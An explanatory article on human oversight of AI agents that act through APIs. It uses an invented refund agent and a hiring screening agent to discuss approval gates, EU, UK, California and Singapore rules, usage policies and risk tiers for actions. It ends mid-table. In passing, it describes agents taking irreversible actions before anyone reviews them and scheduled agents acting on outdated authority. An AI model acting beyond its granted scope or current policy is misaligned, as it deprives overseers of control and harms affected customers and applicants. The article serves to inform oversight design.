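# Human oversight of AI agents that act through APIs

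## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop of an agent's API calls?

Human oversight of AI agents is how people direct, check and stop software that acts on their behalf. An agent here is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to reach a goal someone gave it. Many of those actions take effect inside other companies' computer systems. For example, an agent might issue a refund through a payment processor, change a customer's record, send an email or deploy new software. It does this through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program ask another to return data or do something.

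Strictly, a *human in the loop* must approve an agent's API call before it happens. A *human on the loop* watches as calls go ahead and can step in. The terms are older than AI agents. Writers on autonomous weapons use them to distinguish weapons that need a human to start an action from those whose actions a human can abort. Writers on agents use "in the loop" more loosely, sometimes for any arrangement that involves a person. This loose usage is harmful here because an API call usually takes effect at once in somebody else's system.

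The *refund agent* is an invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An online shop uses it to answer customers who want their money back. A hundred tickets arrive each hour, and each starts a separate run of the agent. A run makes eight calls. Five only read data: the ticket, the customer's record, the order, the delivery status and the shop's refund policy. The other three are writes, meaning they change something: one pays a refund of $60 on average, one updates the customer's record, and one emails the customer. In total, the agent makes 800 calls an hour, 300 of them writes, and pays out $6,000 in refunds.

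### How the agent acts

A language model produces text, so it cannot move money by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". Developers give the model a list of tools, each with a description and a required format for its inputs. To use a tool, the model outputs a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Claude's tool calls also include an identifier for matching the result to the request, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The refund agent's tool call might name the function "issue_refund" and give an order number and the amount, $60.

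Ordinary software then takes over. Engineers call the software around the model the *harness*, and Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe it as the layer that supplies control logic, constraints and a view of what the agent is doing. The refund agent's harness works like this:

1. It checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, then applies whatever rules the shop has written, such as a ceiling on refunds.
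2. It sends an API request to the payment processor, together with a credential. This is a key or access token that identifies the shop, and its *credential scope* is the set of operations that it permits.
3. The processor checks the credential and makes the refund or rejects the request. Either way it returns a result.
4. The harness passes the result to the model as new input. The model's next output is another tool call or a final answer, and the loop goes round again until no calls remain.

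Between step 1 and step 2, the refund is only a proposal. Any system for approving calls one at a time depends on this interval. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue for separating three decisions: what the model proposes, what the harness allows and what the outside service finally authorises. A person can step in at the second decision and hold the refund.

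The organisation that uses an agent does not always control the gap between a tool request and its execution. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. It has usually carried out those operations by the time the customer's software receives the response, so the software cannot hold them for a person's approval.

An agent's actions are comparatively easy to check when it works through an API, because each call names its operation and arguments, and the service can log both. An agent that uses a website by mouse and keyboard is much harder to check, since the meaning of a click depends on what was on the screen. But a well-formed API call can still be wrong. For example, it could give an amount as $600 instead of $60, and both are valid values.

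Every outside service has its own API, and connecting an agent to each separately is laborious. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools, is commonly used to avoid this work. A program called an MCP server publishes a list of tools. The agent's software fetches the list, shows it to the model and sends the model's calls back to the server. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. The standard specifies the form of the exchange but, as Zhu and Cai caution, does not establish that a tool is safe or that a server is trustworthy.

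### Who can see a call, and who can stop it

At least five parties have a stake in a single refund. The *model provider* runs the model. The *deployer*, here the shop, is the organisation that uses the agent in its own work and under its own authority. The payment processor is a *third-party service*, an outside company whose API the agent calls. The fourth and fifth parties are the user who made the request and the person affected by the result, who may be someone else.

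| Party | In the refund example | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that runs the model | The text that reaches the model and the tool calls that come back | The model's responses, and the shop's access to the model |
| Deployer | The shop | The whole run, if it keeps logs | Any call its own software is about to send, or the whole agent |
| Third-party service | The payment processor | The refund request and the credential, without the ticket behind them | The refund, and later requests that use the same key |
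| User | The customer who wrote the ticket | The email at the end | Very little, unless the shop offers a way to cancel or reach a person |
| Person affected | That customer, or another whose record the agent changes by mistake | The consequence | Nothing beforehand; a complaint comes later |

The model provider has a limited view of what an agent is doing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on nearly a million tool calls made through the company's public API, reports that the company could not reliably join separate requests into one session. It also could not tell whether the financial trades in its data were real or simulated, or whether a customer's staff later reviewed the agent's output. The payment processor sees the amount and a valid key, but neither shows whether the parcel went missing or whether anyone at the shop checked.

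Only the deployer, then, can compare the ticket, the run and the outgoing call, though it still depends on the other parties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes responsibility for managing agents' risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that none of them can ensure an agent's reliability alone. Laws and contracts divide the duties in their own ways. In practice, if the shop does not arrange for a person to see a refund before it goes out, probably no other party can.

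### Runs with nobody present

Much of the discussion about keeping a person in the loop assumes a user at a screen. In a chat, the user reads the replies as they arrive and can object to them or answer a request for confirmation.

The refund agent starts a run automatically whenever a ticket arrives, because the shop's help-desk system sends it a *webhook*, an automatic message from one program to another when an event occurs. Other agents start on a schedule, such as at two every morning. Either way, the agent can read, decide, pay and send its email while everyone at the shop is asleep.

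Moving the refund agent into a chat window would not obviously help either, because the person present would be the customer, who wants the money. If the customer clicks "yes, refund me", the shop still has no check on whether it owes the refund. A person's presence provides oversight only when that person has both the authority and a reason to say no.

A log can also contain human text when no human was steering the agent. The person who writes a ticket, for example, plays no part in the calls that follow. Anthropic ran into this problem when it had Claude classify the tool calls in its sample and estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. Manual checks found cases where Claude had identified human involvement that did not exist, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as an upper bound. A classifier with that fault could mark all 800 of the refund agent's hourly calls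 as supervised even if nobody at the shop had seen any of them.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) makes the same assumption when it says that a person who can refuse a tool call "SHOULD" always be present. In such specifications, "should" marks a recommendation and "must" a requirement, and the page leaves the design of the interaction to whoever builds the application. The protocol does let a server respond to a call by requesting more input, such as a confirmation, and the agent's software then sends the call again with the answer attached. If the agent runs unattended, somebody must already have set up a queue for these requests, assigned a named person to watch it, and decided what happens to a pending action, such as a refund, if no answer comes. The software that holds the action in the meantime is an *approval gate*.

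Scheduled agents pose a further difficulty because their permissions can outlast the circumstances in which someone granted them. Zhu and Cai distinguish an agent's lasting memory from its lasting authority, and point out that a scheduled agent may encounter changed policies, expired assumptions or people not considered in the original decision. If the shop shortens its returns period in March, an agent working from January's instructions will still have a working key and will keep paying refunds under the old terms.

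### Where a person can stand

A person can set an agent's goal and permissions, approve its plan, approve a single call, watch a run, or review it afterwards, and each position gives a different view. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is the best account of how people use these positions. It is based on interviews with 17 developers about the coding agents they used at work. All were experienced with agents, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The study therefore shows what skilled people do in good conditions, which is probably better than what a busy refund desk would manage.

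Setting the goal and permissions is the only position that covers every unattended run. A $100 refund limit in the harness stops a $600 refund, but not a $60 refund to the wrong customer. Goals written in ordinary language also leave a lot open. For example, "give refunds where appropriate" doesn't specify the amount or the evidence required. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers differed widely in how much of this work they did. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, another had barely changed the default settings, and several felt they had little control over what the agent then did.

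Plan approval comes next in time. The model writes out what it is going to do (check the order, refund it if the parcel is lost, update the record, email the customer), and a person approves the plan or sends it back. The person can catch a wrong approach, such as a refund where the policy calls for a replacement. Even a careful approver cannot catch a wrong argument in a later call, because the model has not written it yet. The plan may reasonably say "Refund the order", but the $600 first appears in the sixth call. Zhu and Cai make this point in general terms. The interviews suggest that a later review may also miss the mistake, since several developers treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done.

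A person who approves the call itself does see the $600, and the error is plain if the screen also shows the order total. If the screen shows only an order number and an amount, the approver has nothing to compare the amount with. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on the design of approvals for agents, attributes this problem to the fact that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, a $60 refund looks the same whether it is the first on an order or the fourth. Zhu and Cai warn that an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds, and the refund agent produces 300 writes an hour.

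A person who watches an agent's run can see the sequence of API calls but gives up the power to veto each one. They can notice that the agent is repeatedly refunding the same order and halt it. Halting prevents only later calls, because the refunds that alerted the person have already gone out.

The evidence is mixed on whether people watch their agents. The developers in the interviews rarely followed their agents in real time, and those who looked mostly glanced. One found that redirecting an agent mid-run did not work and that stopping it and starting over was better. Anthropic, by contrast, found signs of active monitoring among users of Claude Code, its coding agent. Newer users let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session people did so in over 40%. Yet interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced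 ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching the agent, and argues that the important thing is being in a position to intervene when it matters.

That reading is plausible for code, with some reservations. Anthropic concedes that experienced users may take on harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%), which sounds more like steering a colleague than preventing harm. Developers can also test code before they release it, but the refund agent's email goes out without a testing stage.

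Reviewing afterwards gives the fullest view, because the reviewer has the whole run, its results and any complaints. The reviewer can also compare runs, which is how someone would notice forty refunds going to one address. The developers in the interviews discussed this form of oversight most, and they found it tiring because there was a great deal of code, they had not written it, and they had to read it again with every fix. What the shop can repair after a review depends on the action. It can restore a customer's record if it kept the old version, and it may be able to recover a mistaken refund, with some effort and ill will. Once the customer has read the email, sending it is an *irreversible action*, one whose effects nobody can reasonably undo. Zhu and Cai observe that if an agent takes such an action before anyone hears of it, the person has been notified but has exercised no control.

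## What do laws, regulators and contracts require, and of whom?

Most AI agents may lawfully make API calls that no person has approved. Legal duties of human oversight apply to particular uses, such as hiring and lending, and fall mainly on the company that assembles the system and the company that uses it. Most of these duties probably don't apply to the refund agent. For contrast, suppose the same shop also builds a *screening agent* on the same general-purpose language model. This agent reads job applications, scores each applicant, invites the best to interview and emails rejections to the rest.

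Four kinds of instrument are relevant to these two agents. Binding law applies whether or not a company agrees to it. Official guidance explains how an authority reads the law or what it considers good practice. Examples are the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Contract terms bind only those who accept them. Technical standards have no legal force of their own, but a law or contract can give them some.

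| Instrument | Kind | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law | AI Act providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Law | Mainly AI Act providers of systems that deal directly with people or generate content | 2 August 2026 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Law | Organisations that decide why and how to use personal data | 25 May 2018 |
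| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Law | The same, in the UK | 5 February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Law | Larger businesses making significant decisions about Californians | 1 January 2027 |
| European Commission's draft guidelines | Guidance | Nobody | Draft of 19 May 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Guidance | Nobody | January 2026, revised in May and June |
| Model providers' usage policies | Contract | Their customers | When the customer accepts them |
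| Model Context Protocol | Technical standard | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | When a developer adopts it |

### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act gives companies duties according to their role. An *AI Act provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. This is different from a "model provider". If the shop builds a screening agent on another company's model, the shop is the AI Act provider of the agent. It is also the deployer, because it uses the agent in its own work, and it would still be the deployer if it bought the agent ready-made. *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker on the Commission's guidelines for Article 50, explains that a deployer does not need technical control of the system.

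Article 14 requires AI Act providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as amended up to 27 July 2026. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The AI Act provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the screening agent, the provider might build an approval gate or instruct the employer to have a recruiter check the rejections.

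Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | For the screening agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that applicants with career breaks score unusually low |
| (b) | Stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny | Remember that a ranked list invites agreement |
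| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 62 measures and what it leaves out |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone the agent scored poorly |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halt a run before more rejections go out, without losing the remaining applications |

Ability (e) requires designers to provide a working control, but ability (b) requires only awareness of automation bias, which is a modest safeguard if people who know about the bias still show it.

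Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to follow the AI Act provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the AI Act provider and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and tell applicants when such a system is helping to decide about them. An employer that assigned oversight to a trainee with no authority to press the stop button would fail Article 26 even if the agent's design satisfied Article 14.

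None of this applies yet. The rules for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed and do not depend on whether technical standards are ready. It also says that a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A screening agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for some time. How long would depend on what regulators count as a significant change, including whether replacing the underlying model counts, since companies may well do that more often than they redesign the agent.

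Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system. For hiring systems, this duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, so a city council using the screening agent would have to do the assessment, but an online shop would not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was seeking comments on a template for the assessment.

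### Which agents are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It may be a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. Otherwise, its intended purpose must appear in Annex III, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas including employment, education and essential services. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* explains that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, and describes the Commission's thinking about agents as preliminary.

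Annex III does not list refunds. Its entries for essential private services concern credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, so the refund agent is probably not high-risk. That could change if, for example, the agent started scoring customers for a pay-later scheme or the shop used the agent's records to evaluate support staff, because Annex III lists both purposes.

The refund agent does have to comply with Article 50, which requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives a customer-service chatbot as an example, and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also lists an exception for tools that help a human representative who delivers the final reply. So if an employee writes the refund email with the agent's help, the notice may be unnecessary.

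A person's involvement matters much less to whether a system is high-risk. The screening agent plainly has a listed purpose, and the European Commission uses CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use in its *AI Act* overview. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a recruiter's final approval would not take the agent out of the category, because adding a person does not change what a system is for. Once a system is classified as high-risk, the law requires human oversight of it.

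The AI Act has a narrow exemption, which the Commission calls the filter. A provider can claim it for a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The person's role can help show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. But on the Commission's reading, a system that produces a specific recommendation about a case is doing more than preparation. An agent that marks an applicant "reject" and waits for a recruiter to agree would therefore not count as preparatory. The exemption is also unavailable to any system that profiles people. Profiling includes predicting people's performance at work, which scoring applicants usually involves.

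Splitting the agent into harmless-looking parts doesn't help either. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary on the draft, notes that software that extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews can qualify for the exemption. But if the shop connects a CV reader to a scoring tool and an interview scheduler, the Commission would assess the combination as one system, and it gives agents that work through linked actions as an example. This is one of the few places where European guidance deals directly with chains of actions, although it covers only how to classify the chain, not how anyone should supervise it.

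The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission extended the consultation on them to 23 July 2026. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that adoption is planned for the end of 2026. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft on 12 November.

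### How a company becomes an AI Act provider

A company can take on a provider's heavier duties under the AI Act without developing anything. Under Article 25, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third route covers general-purpose AI systems and is the easiest to take by accident. For example, an HR manager who subscribes to a general office assistant and tells it to rank job applicants has given it a high-risk purpose. Data Protection Report lists both this and building a CV-sifting agent as ways to become a provider.

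The new AI Act provider must manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, assess the system against the Act's requirements, declare that it conforms, affix the CE mark and register it in an EU database. It must also satisfy Article 14 for a system whose inner workings another company controls. Data Protection Report points out that doing all this is harder once the assistant is in use than during development.

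The Commission considers that a ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service does not alone relieve the company selling the assistant of responsibility if its examples or marketing promote such uses. A product that its seller presents as suitable for almost anything, without consistent limits, also counts as intended for high-risk uses. The seller is then the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. If the seller clearly and consistently excludes hiring, a customer who uses the product for hiring anyway becomes the provider instead.

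Article 25 also requires the AI Act provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party supplying a tool, service or component that the provider integrates into the system. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the AI Act provider needs in order to comply. If the screening agent calls an outside service to verify applicants' qualifications, the supplier of that service may have to sign such an agreement. The refund agent's payment processor would not, because the refund agent is not high-risk.

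These boundaries are contested. Sixteen arbitral institutions wrote to the Commission in July 2026 that its draft guidelines risk putting duties on the wrong actors, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration*. Their concern was whether an institution that administers a dispute should be responsible for AI used by the tribunal that decides it. A similar difficulty arises when one company sets up an agent and another relies on its result. When it published the draft in May, the Commission said it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 with more detailed examples.

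### Does Article 14 require approval of every action?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act can be read as requiring a person to approve each consequential action, or as requiring only that someone supervises the system effectively. The two readings lead to very different designs for an agent that makes hundreds of API calls an hour.

The argument for approval starts from ability (d), under which a person must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". An ordinary screening tool outputs a score, which has no effect until a recruiter acts on it. An agent's output may be a tool call that software carries out almost immediately. A person can't disregard a call that has already run, or reverse a rejection email that the applicant has read. On this view, a person has ability (d) over irreversible actions only if the software holds them for approval before carrying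 them out.

However, the wording mostly favours supervision. The Act requires the system to *enable* people to intervene, and Article 14 has no general rule that they must approve an action before it happens. The stop control in ability (e) makes most sense for a system that is already acting. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to helping people decide "if, when and how to intervene". The strongest evidence is paragraph 5, which requires prior confirmation in one case. A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This rule would be largely redundant if Article 14 already required approval for everything.

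The supervision reading is therefore stronger, but it requires more of a deployer than watching a dashboard. Oversight has to be effective, and its aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the screening agent can send 200 rejections before anyone could reasonably notice a fault, a stop button does little to protect those 200 applicants. The shop might satisfy Article 14 by holding rejections for a day while a recruiter examines the batch, even if the recruiter doesn't approve each one. Invitations to interview could go out at once because they are easier to correct.

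No court has settled the matter, and none has applied the duties to an agent, because they are not yet in force. The Commission has promised further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Harmonised standards may also help, because a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. In May 2026, Data Protection Report listed three that were available as drafts for public comment, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. None of them is mainly about human oversight.

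### When must a person make the decision?

Data protection law comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a human decision in each case, and it is already in force. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

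An automatic rejection by the screening agent is a clear candidate for Article 22, since losing a chance at a job is significant. The refund agent is a harder case. Paying a refund in full is unlikely to infringe anyone's rights, but refusing one might count as a legal effect if the customer was entitled to the money, even if it's only $60. If Article 22 applies, the shop would probably rely on the contract exception, and would need to let customers reach an employee with the power to overturn the refusal. So the refusals may need more legal attention than the payments, though the shop is likely to worry about the payments.

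A token human sign-off at the end does not stop a decision from being "solely" automated, according to guidance that Europe's data protection regulators endorsed in 2018. Under that guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the escape further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, one applicant asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there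 would be a gap in people's protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, having made no decision, would not have to.

This matters for agents because they often act on results that other companies' APIs return. Suppose the refund agent gets a fraud score from an outside service and refuses nearly every customer who scores above 80. The fraud service doesn't receive the ticket or send the refusal, yet it may have made the decision under Article 22. A company that gives the score less weight could distinguish itself from SCHUFA's customers, because the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. Still, a supplier can't assume that its customer's employee will count as the human decision-maker.

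UK law and California's regulations both have special provisions for automated decisions, and both define what human involvement exempts a decision from them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced the UK definition when it replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. California's definition is in regulations under its consumer privacy law and has three conditions.

| Law | What counts as human involvement | Effect if there is enough of it |
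|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | The decision is not based "solely" on automated processing; regulators look for authority, competence and attention to all relevant data | Article 22 does not apply, subject to *SCHUFA* |
| UK GDPR | "Meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision, considering among other things how far profiling produced it | The special safeguards for automated decisions do not apply |
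| California | A person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | The technology is outside the rules on automated decisions |

The UK test is an open standard. It can adapt to unusual arrangements, but a deployer may not know whether it has passed until a regulator or court decides. California's test is easier to design for. For example, a recruiter who sees only names, scores and reject buttons may understand the scores and have full authority, but she fails the remaining condition because she has not reviewed the other relevant information. The deployer could fix the screen by showing her the application, but she would still have to read it. None of the three laws sets a minimum review time, so a deployer could show reviewers the relevant information but give them far too little time to read it.

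The UK and California also differ in the consequences of failing. The UK now permits most significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, including information about the decision and a chance to contest it with a person. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more tightly restricted. In California, a business that uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision must give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. Significant decisions include those about employment, housing, education, healthcare and lending. An ordinary shop refund does not obviously fit any of these categories.

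If the recruiter reviews each applicant properly, Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules may not apply to the shop. The screening agent remains high-risk under the AI Act regardless of her review.

### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore has official guidance specifically for AI agents. The first version of its framework appeared on 22 January 2026, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework creates no legal duties, but it is much more specific than Article 14 about when a person should step in.

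IMDA begins by conceding that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. It recommends checkpoints where an agent must wait for approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or taking a step that could create liability
- irreversible actions, for which its examples are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
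- actions above a limit that the user has set, such as purchases over a certain amount.

Read literally, this list of irreversible actions would require a person to approve every payment and email the refund agent sends. The agent sends 100 of each an hour, so a person would face an approval every 18 seconds, even before counting changes to customer records. IMDA probably does not intend this. Elsewhere, its framework describes a level of autonomy at which an agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Under that approach, the shop could let a $60 refund through and hold a $600 one for approval.

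Under the framework, approval requests should also be short and make the risk clear. For complicated work, the reviewer may need to edit the agent's plan, and for high-risk actions an organisation can require a written reason. If no supervisor is reachable, or the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers, the software should refuse by default.

More unusually, IMDA recommends auditing the reviewers. Organisations can track how often each person rejects or changes an action and how quickly they respond. Few rejections or very short response times may be a sign of rubber-stamping. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous. If only one refund in a hundred is wrong, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them, but a careless reviewer could have the same approval rate. The shop would need to check a sample of approved refunds to tell the two apart.

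The framework includes case studies that companies contributed. X0PA, a recruitment software company, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. It shows recruiters the reasons for each ranking and trains them to recognise likely failures, such as the agent misreading an unconventional career. This is close to what the shop would need for its screening agent. However, the case study gives no figures on how often recruiters overrule the agent, so it is evidence of a sensible design but little evidence of results. Tencent's coding agent needs less approval for lower-risk actions. It can read files without approval, while permission to edit them lasts for one session. A developer can approve a command permanently for a project, but the software prompts for approval again if a later version of the command looks suspicious.

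IMDA advises deployers to set security and performance obligations in their contracts with other companies, and to ask suppliers for API keys with limited scope, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, IMDA advises the deployer to consider another supplier or give the agent less to do. A Singaporean shop that followed this advice would have the records to investigate a bad refund, regardless of whose system caused it.

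*Singapore Consensus 2026* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international research report with no official force, includes a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Human oversight is Principle 10, listed under operation and monitoring alongside separate principles on checking agents as they run, interrupting them and making their behaviour legible. The separation is useful because appointing someone to oversee the refund agent does not give that person an understanding of what it is doing or a means of stopping it, and they need both.

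### Contracts and technical standards

Model providers set their own requirements through usage policies, which customers must accept to use the API. These policies can apply years before a law does, and in countries with no law on the subject.

Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review content or decisions before they become final in high-risk uses, in fields such as law, healthcare, insurance, finance and employment. This puts a human in the loop in the strict sense. The customer must also disclose the use of AI. The requirements seem to cover the screening agent, since the policy lists résumé screening and hiring tools among the employment uses. But they apply only to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses, and a job applicant is not obviously a consumer. Given this uncertainty, a cautious company would assume that the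 requirements apply.

OpenAI's policy, as revised in October 2025, prohibits automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, credit, housing, education, insurance and medicine. The wording is broader than Anthropic's but less exact, since it does not specify the reviewer's qualifications or what the review must involve. A shop could plausibly comply by having any trained recruiter confirm rejections. Neither policy names refunds, and a routine $60 payment is hard to describe as a high-stakes decision.

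These terms are hard to enforce. A model provider can suspend a customer's access, but Anthropic found in its research on agents, described earlier, that it could not tell whether a customer's staff later reviewed an agent's output. The people most affected, such as applicants whom an agent rejects, usually can't enforce the terms either, because they have no contract with the model provider.

The shop's contract with its payment processor typically makes the shop responsible for transactions carried out with its credentials. Such contracts do not require a person to approve refunds, but the shop bears the loss when one is wrong, so it has a financial reason to check them.

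Ordinary liability law can have a similar effect. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had told a customer, contrary to the airline's policy, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to refund the difference and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The chatbot in this case only gave information, and the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. The refund agent's owner could face a similar claim if the agent's emails promised customers money under the wrong terms.

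Technical standards are weaker still. The best-known example is the Model Context Protocol's recommendation that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. The protocol's 2025 revisions also recommended that applications show users a tool's inputs before sending them and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. Their introductory principles were stricter, requiring applications to get a user's explicit consent before calling any tool. According to the same text, however, the protocol itself could not enforce this. If the shop wants a supplier's software to ask for consent, it has to write the requirement into the contract and test that the request for confirmation appears.

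## Which actions should wait for a person?

For most agents, the law lets the deployer decide which actions need a person's approval. If the shop held every write for approval, its reviewers would face 300 requests an hour, but with no holds every mistake would take effect. The practical approach is to hold only the actions where a mistake is likely or expensive.

### What makes an action risky

The most common criterion is reversibility. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by reversibility and by impact (how much damage a wrong action would do). An action can score very differently on the two. For example, nobody can unsend the refund agent's email, but most of its emails only notify a customer that $60 is on its way.

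*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) uses ideas from database research to show that reversibility also depends on more than whether an "undo" exists. Deleting a record twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but paying an invoice twice sends the money twice. Undoing an action may leave some of its consequences in place, as when a company withdraws an offer that a supplier has already acted on. Undoing can also cause a new error. If a payment request times out, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through, and reversing it without checking could refund money that nobody paid.

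Several other things matter:

- **Who bears the loss.** The shop pays for a mistaken refund, but a customer suffers if the agent emails her address to a stranger. A shop that counts only its own losses will review too little of the second kind.
- **How sensitive the data is.** This applies to reads as well as writes, since nobody can make a recipient forget a medical record.
- **Whether the action is new.** The shop has no record of how often the agent gets an unfamiliar action wrong.
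- **Whether the effect leaves the organisation.** The shop can restore its own database, but it can't restore a bank's or empty a customer's inbox.

Relying on only one of these criteria can produce far too many approval requests. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal AI agents, uses a version of the last one. Tools that stay within the agent's own software run without approval, but by default the user must approve every call that reaches outside it. All eight of the refund agent's calls do, even the order lookup, so this policy would produce 800 requests an hour.

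Another mistake is to give a whole agent one rating. The refund agent both reads a policy and pays out money, and these actions shouldn't get the same treatment. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores whole agents on factors that include reversibility, authority to act and how data can leave, which could still help a company decide which of its agents need the most attention.

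### Four tiers

A common scheme has four tiers: allow the action, allow it and notify someone, require approval, or forbid it. The tiers' names vary; *AgentTrust* (2026), a proposal for software that intercepts agents' actions, calls them allow, warn, review and block.

Huang and Zhou recommend checking the forbidden list first, then the allowed list, and sending everything else to a person. This order prevents a broad permission from overriding a prohibition, and an action nobody anticipated will wait instead of going through.

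Notifying a person about an action is useful only if they can still do something about it. Notification therefore suits record changes and refunds, but not emails, which the shop should either let the agent send without review or hold for approval.

Here is one way to sort the refund agent's calls:

| Call | Usual tier | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Allow | None |
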